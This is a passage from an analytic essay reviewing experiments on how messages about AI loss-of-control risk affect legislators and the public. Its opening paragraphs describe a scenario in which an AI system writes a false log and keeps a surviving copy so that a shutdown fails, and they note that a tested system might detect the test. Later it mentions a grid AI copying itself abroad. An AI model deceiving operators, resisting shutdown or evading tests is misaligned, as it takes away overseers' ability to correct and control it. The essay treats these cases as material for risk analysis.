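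Chin and colleagues take the reply further by starting from what people need to stay in control. They argue that disrupting those requirements is enough to make people lose control, even if the AI gains none. One requirement is a working control loop, in which people sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. At the power company, the false log misled people about what was happening and the surviving copy made their intervention fail, so the city lost control of its power purchases regardless of what was going on inside the software.

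This analysis identifies what failed, but the council can't predict from it alone whether the next repair will hold. It also needs to know what training rewarded and how a pause would interfere with that. Engineers could check by repeatedly pausing an isolated copy of the system, closing each way it found around the pause, and seeing whether it found another. If the copy stopped finding new ways, that would be reassuring but not conclusive, since it might have detected the test.

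## An email experiment with US state legislators

The experiments on agentic framing paid ordinary people to read about AI, whereas legislators have to fit the subject in among many other demands. Researchers can study legislators at work with a field experiment, in which they randomly vary something in people's normal surroundings and record what those people do. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who run an AI governance lab at Purdue University, conducted one with all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators.

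The researchers worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank and sent each legislator one of six emails, chosen at random, with an invitation to a webinar that December. Some emails told a story, while others gave neutral expert information with a fact sheet. A control email gave only some background on the think tank and a link to its website.

The emails also differed in their issue frame, the side of AI they emphasized. Some concerned economics and geopolitics, such as growing competition between the US and China. Others concerned social and ethical effects, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition.

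Schiff and Schiff counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the control email, about as much as expert information did. This surprised the researchers, because people in AI policy emphasize technical expertise so heavily. The economic and ethical frames also did equally well, among both Democrats and Republicans.

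### What a 30% increase amounts to

An increase of 30% could mean going from 10 legislators per thousand to 13, or from 200 to 260. Schiff and Schiff's summary of the experiment for a London School of Economics blog gives neither the rate for each group nor a confidence interval. One outside clue to the rates comes from *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?*, in which Senninger and Seeberg report that 25.3% of the Danish politicians they emailed clicked on a link, and describe this as on par with the American experiment.

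Suppose, then, that 25% of the state legislators engaged overall, that the three kinds of message went to equal numbers, and that stories and expert information worked equally well. If *c* is the rate in the control group,

(*c* + 1.3*c* + 1.3*c*) ÷ 3 = 0.25, so *c* ≈ 0.21.

About 208 of every thousand legislators would have engaged with the control email and 271 with either the story or the expert-information email, a difference of 63. With groups of about 2,400, the 95% confidence interval for that difference would run from roughly 39 to 86. The comparison between stories and expert information would have a margin of error of about 25 per thousand either way, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for one of them. These figures are illustrative and depend heavily on the overall engagement rate. If only 3.2% of legislators had engaged, the difference would be eight per thousand.

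The 30% figure is also weaker evidence for storytelling than it seems, because the control email contained almost nothing about AI. Legislators who received it had less to be curious about and only an organization's website to visit. The comparison between stories and expert information is a fairer test of storytelling, and in that comparison the two did equally well.

### Why the evidence is unusual, and where it stops

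Because legislators were randomly assigned to receive a story or a fact sheet, the two groups were similar on average. ControlAI's briefings had no such comparison group. The emails also reached almost all state legislators, whereas only about 2% of state legislative offices answered the survey that Jacobson and colleagues used to study party division over AI. Demand effects, in which participants change their answers because they guess what the researchers want, probably had little influence on the results, since legislators were deciding whether an email was worth their time.

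The experiment did not test loss-of-control messages. A warning that people may become unable to stop an AI system lacks the familiar adversary found in competition with China and the identifiable victim of a wrongful arrest.

A click doesn't show belief either. A legislator might open a story about AI because it sounds ridiculous, while another who is already worried might see no need to read it. Of the four senses of registering, engagement is closest to priority, since it means giving the subject a few minutes that could have gone to something else. Even so, engagement can be a weak sign of interest. For *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) emailed 6,509 state legislators about childhood trauma. For every thousand who received the first email, about 187 opened it, 32 clicked through to a policy brief and two or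 three asked to consult a researcher. Mentioning economic impact in the subject line increased the number who opened the email but not the number who clicked.

Stories that attract attention can also reduce support. *When tried and true advocacy strategies backfire* (2021) reports that stories about childcare sometimes lowered state legislators' support for public investment in it. Purtle and colleagues describe an experiment on the same subject in which stories lowered support among Republicans and raised it among Democrats.

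Purtle and colleagues could not tell whether legislators or their staff had clicked, and in many offices it may have been an assistant. Some email systems also block the tracking. The Danish result eases the first concern a little, because local candidates in Denmark have no staff to handle their email and still clicked at a similar rate. Staff interest also matters, since assistants often decide what a legislator sees.

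A more serious problem is that the experiment took place about a year before the release of ChatGPT, when few states had acted on AI. Kraczon (2022), in *The State of State AI Policy (2021-22 Legislative Session)*, named five that had recently passed laws to study or restrict its use. *State Legislators Share Insights on Local AI Regulation*, from the Council on Criminal Justice, cites figures from New York University researchers showing that 41 states passed more than a hundred AI laws in 2024 alone. Schiff and Schiff found that legislators in states without an AI law were significantly more likely to engage. Few legislators now work in such states, so they might well engage less with the same emails today.

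### Stories in other experiments with officials

Later trials have compared stories with plain information more directly, with mixed results. *The power of lived experience in optimizing US policymakers' engagement* (2024) reports five email trials on substance use, run by Elizabeth Long and colleagues at Penn State. Policymakers clicked on a fact sheet more often when the sender described their own experience of substance use or their own reasons for studying it. When the sender told someone else's story, policymakers opened the email, replied and clicked less often than with a plain version. In the fifth trial, however, stories drew more replies whoever sent them.

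Long suspects that policymakers find it inauthentic when a sender tells someone else's story (Brennen 2025, *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention*). The recipients were also a friendly audience, because the Penn State team had picked them for their public statements or legislative work on substance use.

If the finding carries over to AI, advocates face a difficulty because nobody has lived through a catastrophic loss of control, so any story about one is hypothetical. But a researcher can truthfully explain why they work on the problem, and an engineer can describe a time when an AI agent got around a restriction.

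*Email outreach attracts the US policymakers' attention to climate change* (Loria, Pugel and colleagues, 2025) describes four email trials with between 6,642 and 7,620 participants each. Some messages appealed to social norms, emphasized numbers or used emotional language. In all four trials, a control message with none of these techniques led more policymakers to click on the fact sheet.

For *Nudging policymakers on gendered impacts of policy* (2023), Bochon, Dean and colleagues invited 263 policymakers and advisers in Canada's Northwest Territories to a ten-minute online briefing on how policies affect women and men differently. Half the invitations included the stories of two women. Fourteen people in each group accepted, but four attended from the group that received the stories, compared with ten from the group that received the plain invitation. With such small numbers, the difference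 could be due to chance (p = 0.09). When asked, officials who had not replied gave mundane reasons, including work travel and the hunting season.

The table shows the Canadian results beside those from Denmark, where Senninger and Seeberg emailed 6,035 local election candidates to offer a report on schools or climate change. Each email highlighted one kind of information. The confidence intervals are simple calculations from the published rates and approximate group sizes.

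| Message | Action | Officials per thousand emailed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark: statistics | Clicked | 269 | 247–291 |
| Denmark: public opinion | Clicked | 265 | 243–287 |
| Denmark: party positions | Clicked | 244 | 222–266 |
| Denmark: media coverage | Clicked | 232 | 211–253 |
| Canada: plain invitation | Attended | 77 | 42–136 |
| Canada: two stories | Attended | 30 | 12–75 |

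The Danish differences are small, but Senninger and Seeberg also interviewed 18 of the politicians, and most said they based their work on statistics and public opinion. They tended to learn of a problem from citizens and then look up the numbers. An official with these habits could easily miss loss of control, because there are no annual figures for it and constituents are much more likely to complain about a school.

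### The sender and the time scale

The study most similar to the AI experiment is *Encouraging politicians to act on climate*, a climate study in six countries. Pereira, Giger and colleagues (2025) worked with an Oxford research program that was inviting local politicians to a webinar on cutting emissions. They randomly varied whether the invitation came from a climate scientist or a fellow local politician, and whether it stressed short-term or long-term benefits. They analyzed the 5,298 officials who opened the invitation.

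European officials were 2.3 percentage points more likely to click when a scientist had invited them (p = 0.03). American officials were 4.2 points less likely to, though the confidence interval runs from about −10 to 2. An exploratory analysis of a smaller group, American Republicans, found they were 14.7 points less likely to click when the invitation came from a scientist. García Martínez relied on a list of eminent scientists to get heard in Westminster, and these results suggest the same list might work less well in some American offices. But climate science has been a partisan subject in the US for decades, and an AI researcher may not provoke the same reaction.

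The time scale made little difference. Officials who read about long-term benefits clicked on 0.09 fewer links on average, which was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). This difference was due mainly to the Americans. It is weak evidence that distance in time makes officials less interested. Both versions also promised economic benefits instead of warning of a disaster. Neither the sender nor the time scale measurably affected whether officials clicked on a link to a climate pledge 19 days after the invitation.

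### A direct test of loss-of-control messages

Researchers could build a direct test largely from parts of these experiments. A nonpartisan organization would hold a real briefing on AI. It would invite every state legislator using one of four emails, assigned at random.

| Email | What it adds to the invitation |
|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing |
| Abstract | A statement that people may become unable to correct or stop advanced AI systems |
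| Incident, as a malfunction | A documented case in which an AI system kept running after a command to stop |
| Incident, as an agent's act | The same case, with verbs such as "wanted" and "hid" |

Comparing the abstract email with the malfunction email would test whether a concrete precedent helps, and comparing the two incident emails would test the effect of agentic framing. The sender, subject line and links should be identical in all the emails, and the last three emails should be equally long.

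Purtle and colleagues assigned the same message to every legislator in a state so that legislators would not share different versions with each other. But legislators in the same state tend to behave alike, and with only fifty states the researchers could not reliably detect anything smaller than about a sixfold difference in the odds of opening an email. Assigning messages to individual legislators within each state would give much more precise estimates. Some legislators would forward their emails, but this would probably shrink the measured difference between messages rather than create a false one.

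Even so, the country has only 7,383 state legislators, or about 1,800 for each email. If a quarter of them clicked, the experiment could reliably detect differences of about four percentage points. If only 1% attended the briefing, one email would have to nearly double attendance to show with confidence that it worked better. The organizers should also put a personal code in each invitation. Pereira and colleagues could not match registrations to their emails, because most officials had registered with another address or had staff register for them.

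Clicks and attendance would show which message gets legislators' attention. Meetings would work better than a questionnaire for finding out whether they believe it, because a 2% response rate would leave fewer than forty answers per group. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes briefing about 75 members of a southern state legislature in person, each on four bills picked at random from sixteen, to see how the information changed their positions.

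A version for AI would give half the legislators a briefing on loss of control and the other half an equally long one on another AI risk, such as fraud. Some weeks later, interviewers who did not know which briefing each legislator had received would ask the legislators how plausible and worrying they found loss of control and where they ranked it. With 75 legislators, the study could detect only a very large effect, such as the share who found loss of control plausible rising from 50% to more than 80%. With 300 legislators from several states, it could detect an increase of about 16 percentage points.

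Researchers could then use public records to check whether legislators acted, even if they never replied. They could compare the bills each group sponsored over the following year, along with the legislators' votes and public statements. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* describes a trial that sent state legislators up to 75 emails in thirteen months, then measured their use of research in public discourse in this way.

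A study of briefings would raise harder ethical questions than a single email. Pereira and colleagues chose a light intervention so that their research was unlikely to change any policy, but a briefing that changes a legislator's mind about AI might change a law. Researchers could reduce this concern by studying briefings that an organization already planned to give, telling the legislators about the study, and offering each group the other group's briefing afterward.

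## Experiments with arguments, articles and talks about extinction

Whether a legislator clicks on an email about AI reveals little about what they believe. Several studies gave people arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe, then asked how likely or worrying they found it. The participants were members of the public, not officials, and some of the studies were quite informal.

The simplest method is to ask people the same questions before and after they see a message. The Existential Risk Observatory did this in December 2022 with 500 American and Dutch residents. Each read an article or watched a video, such as a *Washington Post* opinion piece or a clip by the YouTuber PewDiePie (Otto, 2023, *Paper Summary*). In April 2023, the Observatory ran a similar test with 350 Americans and seven media items.

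In March 2026, about 180 people attended a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised questions and counterarguments for about 35 minutes, followed by questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 attendees gave before and after the event, so Soares was helping to measure the effect of his own talk.

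Other studies assigned messages at random, or nearly so. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article, one fearful, one hopeful and one mixed. All three explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an honors thesis by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people read about an AI harm as one victim's story or a statistical account.

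AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a 2024 poll of about 570 Americans, in which each person saw one of ten arguments for AI risk or a decoy. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* describes an experiment from well before ChatGPT, in which the blogger Scott Alexander assigned readers to essays by the last digit of their birth date. Four essays were about AI risk, and a fifth, the placebo, was about whether the universe is a simulation.

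| Study | People | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otto, 2022 test | 500 | None | Average probability of extinction from AI within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3% |
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2023 test | 350 | None | The same probability rose by 4 to 11 points, depending on the item |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 | None | Median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9% |
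| Roniger | 1,200 | Control group | 9% gave the highest risk rating after the fearful article, compared with 2% of the control group |
| *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* | 1,794 | The other version of the story | Concern was 0.06 points higher after one victim's story than after statistics |
| AI Impacts, main round | 500 | Decoy argument | Average probability of extinction or disempowerment rose by about 1.3 points |
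| Slate Star Codex | 3,627 | Placebo essay | Concern rose by about 0.5 points on a ten-point scale |

### The jump from 50% to 70% at Harvard

The mean answer at Harvard rose by only about 6 points, less than the median did, and 61% of the participants gave the same answer both times. The difference comes from the form of the question. Participants chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares reported the midpoint of the range containing the median answer, so the median could move only in jumps. If 44 of the 89 participants had already chosen 60% or more before the talk, one person moving from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range would have raised the median by 20 points.

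The 15 participants who had known only a little about the arguments changed their estimates the most. Of these, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average increase of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. However, participants reported their earlier familiarity only after the event, and those who had just learned a lot may have been more inclined to say they had known little.

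This audience was unusually worried to begin with. Its median answer before the talk was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Kestin and Soares had also told participants to assume that companies develop AI largely unimpeded, which probably raised their answers. Still, 93% of the participants agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so that figure had little room to grow.

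### Why before-and-after comparisons overstate effects

People who are asked the same question again after an hour of discussion about whether AI will kill everyone can guess which answer the speaker would like. Anonymous polling reduces this demand effect but doesn't remove it. Kestin and Soares interpret the fact that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident as a sign of real changes in belief, but a wish to agree with the speaker could raise both the estimates and the reported confidence.

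In the Observatory's tests, participants listed three events that might cause human extinction, read or watched something about AI and extinction, and then made the list again. In the first test, an average of 40% moved AI up the list or added it. Since participants had heard about AI a few minutes earlier, the second list partly tested their memory.

Self-selection makes the results a poor guide to other audiences. People chose to attend the Harvard event, despite or because of its alarming title, and an official who would have stayed home might have reacted differently. Attendees also chose whether to complete the second survey, and forty answered only the first, perhaps because some left early or were unimpressed. If none of those forty had changed their minds, the average increase would have been about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

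Random changes in people's answers can also look like persuasion. One of the Observatory's measures counted any increase in a person's estimate as greater awareness and treated a decrease as no effect. In AI Impacts' main round, 20% of participants raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. Counting only the increases would credit the arguments with persuading a fifth of the participants. Yet if people had simply been moving up or down at random, a gap of that size, roughly 100 people against 75, would arise about one time in fifteen. (The Observatory's average estimates don't have this problem, because decreases count against increases.)

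A comparison group solves much of this. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, for example, a control group saw no headlines. Alexander went further by giving his comparison group a placebo essay, so they also read something long for a study of AI risk. He had about half of his readers skip the first questionnaire, so that they had no earlier number to raise, and their final opinions were much the same as the others'. A commenter objected that fans of the blog might still agree with an essay out of politeness. The placebo does not rule this out, since many readers could tell which essays were meant to persuade them.

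### How long the effects last

Neither the Observatory nor Kestin and Soares questioned participants again weeks later, so they measured opinion only while the message was fresh. Alexander questioned his participants again after a month and found that about two-thirds of the increase in concern remained. All four groups that had read about AI risk were still more concerned than the placebo group. But only 2,347 of the original 3,627 participants returned, and most of his readers already knew the subject fairly well.

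Research on other political subjects suggests that persuasion fades faster. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a persuasive conversation with an AI model remained after one month. Otto cites earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted. If the Harvard increase of 6.4 points faded at any of these rates, 2 to 4 points would remain. Both one-month follow-ups ended long before a typical bill would come to a vote.

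### Fear, hope and counterarguments

Roniger's fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. The fearful article also most increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no significant difference among them, though average support was highest for the hopeful article. People were more likely to support regulation if they thought it would work, which may be why the hopeful article increased support while causing less alarm. This fits the British parliamentarians who took the danger seriously but considered regulation hopeless.

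Participants also found the fearful article less credible, which limited its effect. Roniger wrote only one article for each emotional tone, so other differences between the articles may have affected the results. She describes some of the findings as exploratory.

AI Impacts found its most surprising result by accident. In the first round, it listed counterarguments under each argument, and participants often lowered their estimates of the danger even while calling the argument fairly compelling. Of the 40 people who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 kept it the same. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in the second and fourth rounds, estimates rose overall. A split of 21 to seven is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.01), and the counterarguments are the likely cause, but this hasn't been proven because AI Impacts compared different rounds instead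 of randomly deciding who saw them.

People at Harvard also heard counterarguments, yet their estimates rose. This may be because Soares could answer Kestin's points immediately, whereas AI Impacts left its counterarguments unanswered. If so, an advocate who ignores the obvious objections may persuade an official only until someone else raises them. An experiment could test this by showing people an argument alone, with objections, or with objections and replies.

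An appeal to expert opinion did worst of all the arguments. It cited experts as giving extinction a substantial probability, for example 5%, but participants' own estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. Someone whose estimate is 24% has a good reason to lower that estimate on learning that experts say 5%. The one-sentence statement that García Martínez shows to parliamentarians lists eminent signatories but no probability, so it avoids this effect.

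Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand raised estimates the most, ahead of those about dangerous new agents. Only about 45 people saw each argument in the main round, which is too few to trust this order or to conclude from it that loss of control is better described without agentic framing.

The decoy argument said that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, although it did little to raise their estimates of the danger. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* sensibly suggests that the argument is quite convincing as a claim about music. Campaigners who choose messages by asking whether people find them compelling could likewise choose ones that do little to persuade people of the danger.

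### Vividness and the conjunction rule

Of these studies, Ward's comes closest to testing whether abstractness reduces concern. Every story made people more concerned, and stories about a single victim did so slightly more than statistics. Participants also rated the single-victim stories as more vivid, and in Ward's analysis, vividness accounted for almost all of the difference in concern. (One caption in the summary says the victims' stories were less vivid, apparently by mistake.) *The Affective Bases of Risk Perception* attributes the link between mental images and perceived risk to negative feelings and stress. Its volunteers imagined the bad consequences of risks such as ignoring a medical problem.

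A difference of 0.06 points is tiny on any ordinary rating scale, though. The stories concerned biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons, not loss of control. Ward varied the number of victims and the vividness of the story together, so the experiment cannot fully separate their effects. The most compelling story, about a future victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was the only one that did not come from the news, so a story may not need a real precedent to be effective.

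Adding detail to a story about the future makes the story less probable, because more things have to happen. This is the conjunction rule: the probability of A and B together can't exceed the probability of A alone. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that people will lose control of an important AI system within ten years. An advocate describes one way it could happen, in which a system that runs a power grid copies itself to a foreign data center. If one in five losses of control would involve a power grid, and one in four of those would involve such a copy, the probability of the advocate's scenario is

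0.10 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.005,

or half a percent. The official might nevertheless find the scenario so easy to picture that they put its chance at 15%, which is inconsistent with giving loss of control in general only 10%.

People make this kind of error even when forecasting is their job. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked students in 1982 about the following year. One group estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and another the chance of a California earthquake that would cause such a flood. The average answers were 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood. In a similar test, a group made up mostly of professional forecasters gave a 0.14% chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the US and the Soviet Union. Another group from the same conference gave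 0.47% to a Russian invasion of Poland and such a break. (All four figures are geometric means, which reduce the influence of very high answers.)

Tversky and Kahneman explain that an earthquake makes the flood easier to imagine. People naturally ask how likely a flood would be if the earthquake happened, and their answer raises their estimate of the chance that both happen.

Some of the errors found in this research may be misunderstandings. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) mentions a suggestion that participants interpret "and" and "probability" differently from the researchers, and a study in which paying participants lowered the error rate from 58% to 33%. But the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each forecaster in the diplomatic example saw only one statement, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to mean a break in relations without an invasion.

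Raising an estimate after hearing a scenario can be reasonable. Someone who had forgotten that earthquakes can cause floods should raise their estimate for floods in general when reminded. An official may also learn from the power grid story that a system could survive a shutdown by copying itself. That is a reason to think loss of control is somewhat more likely, but not to expect it to happen in that particular way.

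The opposite error is to dismiss loss of control because any one scenario sounds far-fetched. If there were twenty independent routes to it, each with a probability of half a percent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.995<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.095,

or almost 10%. Tversky and Kahneman warn that relying on scenarios leads people to favor outcomes that follow a neat sequence of likely steps over equally probable ones that can come about in many unlikely ways. A briefing could reduce both errors by describing several routes briefly and asking for the overall probability first.

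Yudkowsky knew about this problem well before he and Soares wrote their book. His 2008 paper, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, included the conjunction fallacy among the biases that could distort beliefs about existential risk. As a remedy in official risk analysis, *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes having one group write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and another, modeled on insurance underwriters, estimate how likely each catastrophe is and what losses it would cause. Because the second group didn't write the accounts, it can approach them skeptically.

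### More concern or more accurate belief

The Observatory counts a rise in concern or in the estimated chance of extinction as success. The summary of Ward's study takes no position on whether more concern is good, and warns that vivid portrayals can go too far, as the television series *Chernobyl* may have done with nuclear power.

One argument for trying to raise concern is that people rarely study a danger they never think about. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that 34% of Americans in its newest survey named AI among the three likeliest causes of human extinction, up from 24% in December 2025. The Observatory argues that greater awareness makes effective regulation considerably more likely. Advocates can also argue that too little concern is the worse error, because it might allow an irreversible catastrophe, while too much might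 delay useful products by some years.

But concern alone doesn't tell officials what to do, just as it didn't tell people who blamed global warming on the ozone hole. Choosing messages by how much they raise concern may also encourage exaggeration. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that techniques that made AI models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The finding concerns chatbots, but a campaign that kept whichever human-written messages alarmed people most could also become less accurate. An official who discovered the exaggeration might then distrust the sound parts of the warning.

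Accuracy is harder to aim for, because nobody knows the correct probability. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. The Harvard event moved its audience further from the researchers' median of 5% but closer to Yampolskiy's estimate. The same survey found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned. Learning about the danger may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to read about it.

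Researchers can still measure accuracy in other ways. They can test whether people know how widely experts disagree, whether they can explain why a shutdown might fail, and whether their estimates follow the conjunction rule. AI Impacts' appeal to expert opinion might help people understand how widely experts disagree, even though it lowered their estimates. Alexander took a step in this direction by asking about separate parts of the argument. His readers' average rating of how likely a superintelligent AI would be to turn hostile rose from 6.4 to 6.8 out of 10, while their belief that human-level AI would become superintelligent within 30 years stayed at 7.3. Answers like these at least show which part of the argument an explanation has affected.

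For officials, accuracy in this sense seems a better aim than concern, because they have to choose among remedies and defend their choice to others. Aiming for accuracy will often raise concern too. A minister who believes that software does only what its engineers wrote should become more worried on learning how training works. But someone who already considers extinction nearly certain might reasonably become less worried after hearing the strongest counterarguments, and a study that measured only concern would count that briefing as a failure.

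## Experiments comparing distant catastrophe with present harms

If loss of control seems too abstract to worry about, people should react more strongly to harm that AI is already causing. Since 2024, several research teams have compared people's reactions to extinction or loss of control with their reactions to nearer harms such as job loss. People usually reacted more strongly to the nearer harms, but distance may not be the reason, because job loss is also more probable than extinction, more familiar and easier to protest against.

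### Whether warnings of catastrophe crowd out other worries

Some critics object to talk of extinction because they think it distracts people from present harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three experiments that tested this. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran them in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

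Most participants read the headlines and opening lines of five news items, all on one topic: catastrophe, present harms or benefits. A control group read none. To keep the writing consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*. The table shows how people who read about catastrophe differed from the control group.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
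|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Present harms are likely within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Present harms would have a large impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
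| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-values need adjusting because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of those tests would probably look significant by chance.

The only sign of distraction is the May estimate of −0.42, which just missed significance after the adjustment. The June experiment didn't reproduce it, and its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.18 to 0.40. If the two estimates are about equally precise, their average is −0.16, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.05. Warnings of catastrophe could therefore make present harms seem slightly less important, but a large effect is unlikely.

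Hoes and Gilardi describe the other main result as greater concern about catastrophe, but the question asked how likely AI was to cause each problem or be capable of causing it, which is closer to plausibility than to worry. People in the June experiment considered AI more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, perhaps because a ten-point scale, like the six-point one in the German survey, limits how severe people can rate a catastrophe.

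The experiments tested distraction in individuals, who can worry about two problems at once more easily than a legislative committee can hold hearings on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the distraction claim largely unsupported, since attention to immediate concerns has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside talk of extinction. This is reassuring but not decisive, because interest in AI has grown overall, and attention to present harms might have grown faster without the warnings.

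### More detail about the same danger

A cleaner test of abstractness would change only how concretely a danger is described. The website Clearer Thinking came close to this in October 2025 with a survey that Travis M. describes in *Study Report*. It asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about 16 possible problems with AI, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). About half of them, chosen at random, read a one-sentence definition of each problem. The others also read a longer description with examples.

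The longer descriptions raised average concern by 0.14 points, which was not statistically significant. Travis M. concludes that more detail doesn't meaningfully increase concern. That is a little too strong, because the sample was probably too small to rule out a true increase of about 0.3 points. The experiment in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, which compared victims' stories with statistics, had more than four times as many participants and detected a smaller difference.

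Adding detail also doesn't always make a description more concrete. The longer description of superintelligence used thought experiments about a billion AI systems working together and an inventor who tells one of them to make as much money as possible, whereas the descriptions of scams and surveillance included things that have happened. The published comparison averages all 16 problems, so it doesn't show whether examples helped for only some of them.

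Superintelligence ranked 13th of the 16 problems, and misinformation ranked first, but the average participant was still more than "somewhat concerned" about superintelligence. A separate item about people gradually ceding control to AI, which gave examples such as software that chooses what people watch online, ranked seventh. This difference in rank may not be meaningful, because many of the averages in the middle of the list were close.

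### Extinction at the bottom of two rankings

Two other studies looked for messages that would get people to act. The Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public around AI risks, worked with the campaign agency Blue State and a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, on *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). The study reports how 1,063 Americans responded to 18 short messages on October 20 and 21, 2025. The messages covered six themes: children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

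The researchers used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each respondent answered 15 questions, and in each one picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and it was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups. People aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six themes, although the paper's abstract puts it last in every demographic group.

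Because each theme had only three messages, one weak message could noticeably lower its average score. Mental health scored poorly largely because of a message about someone who had used AI as a therapist and begun to doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average rose to zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. Better messages might likewise have raised the score for existential risk, though probably not enough to match the score for jobs.

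Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the result: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and respond poorly to dangers they can't relate to their own lives. The message test can't distinguish between these explanations, but the first fits its results poorly. Weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet messages about them did better than messages about existential risk. Messages about children did better too, and that theme led focus groups to talk repeatedly about teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots. The third explanation, which is much the same as the abstractness hypothesis, fits the ranking better.

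In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, ran a preregistered trial with 3,467 British adults. The trial tested eleven arguments about AI's harms, including surveillance, biased algorithms and extinction. According to the lab's own summary, in Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), environmental harm was the strongest predictor of willingness to act and extinction was the weakest. On the lab's index of mobilization, the environment scored 100, job loss 58 and extinction 14. Anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety.

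The link with anger is a correlation, and people who were already angry about AI may have been more willing to act. But if anger does lead people to act, warnings about loss of control may be less effective, because people usually get angry at someone, and readers blame the user less when an AI system chooses how to do harm. A warning that stresses a company's decision to release a system it can't control might make people angrier than one about a scheming machine, though nobody appears to have tested this.

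Social Change Lab has received money from the Climate Emergency Fund, which funds climate activists. ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*, a reprint of the same article, notes that the fund has put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups organizing around data centers and AI. The lab's most prominent finding therefore suits one of its funders, so a replication would be useful, though the funding alone is no reason to dismiss the result.

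### What a relative index hides

Both rankings show only how the arguments compared with one another, so the extinction argument's score of 14 out of 100 does not necessarily mean that it barely worked.

Respondents in a MaxDiff survey must pick the most and least compelling of the four messages on the screen, however strongly they feel about them. A country where people would protest in the streets over all four messages could therefore produce the same ranking as one where people would ignore them all.

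An index with a top score of 100 can mislead in another way, because the result depends on where its designers put zero. Suppose people rate their willingness to act from 1 to 7, and the average is 4.60 after an environmental argument and 4.30 after one about extinction. One way of building an index is

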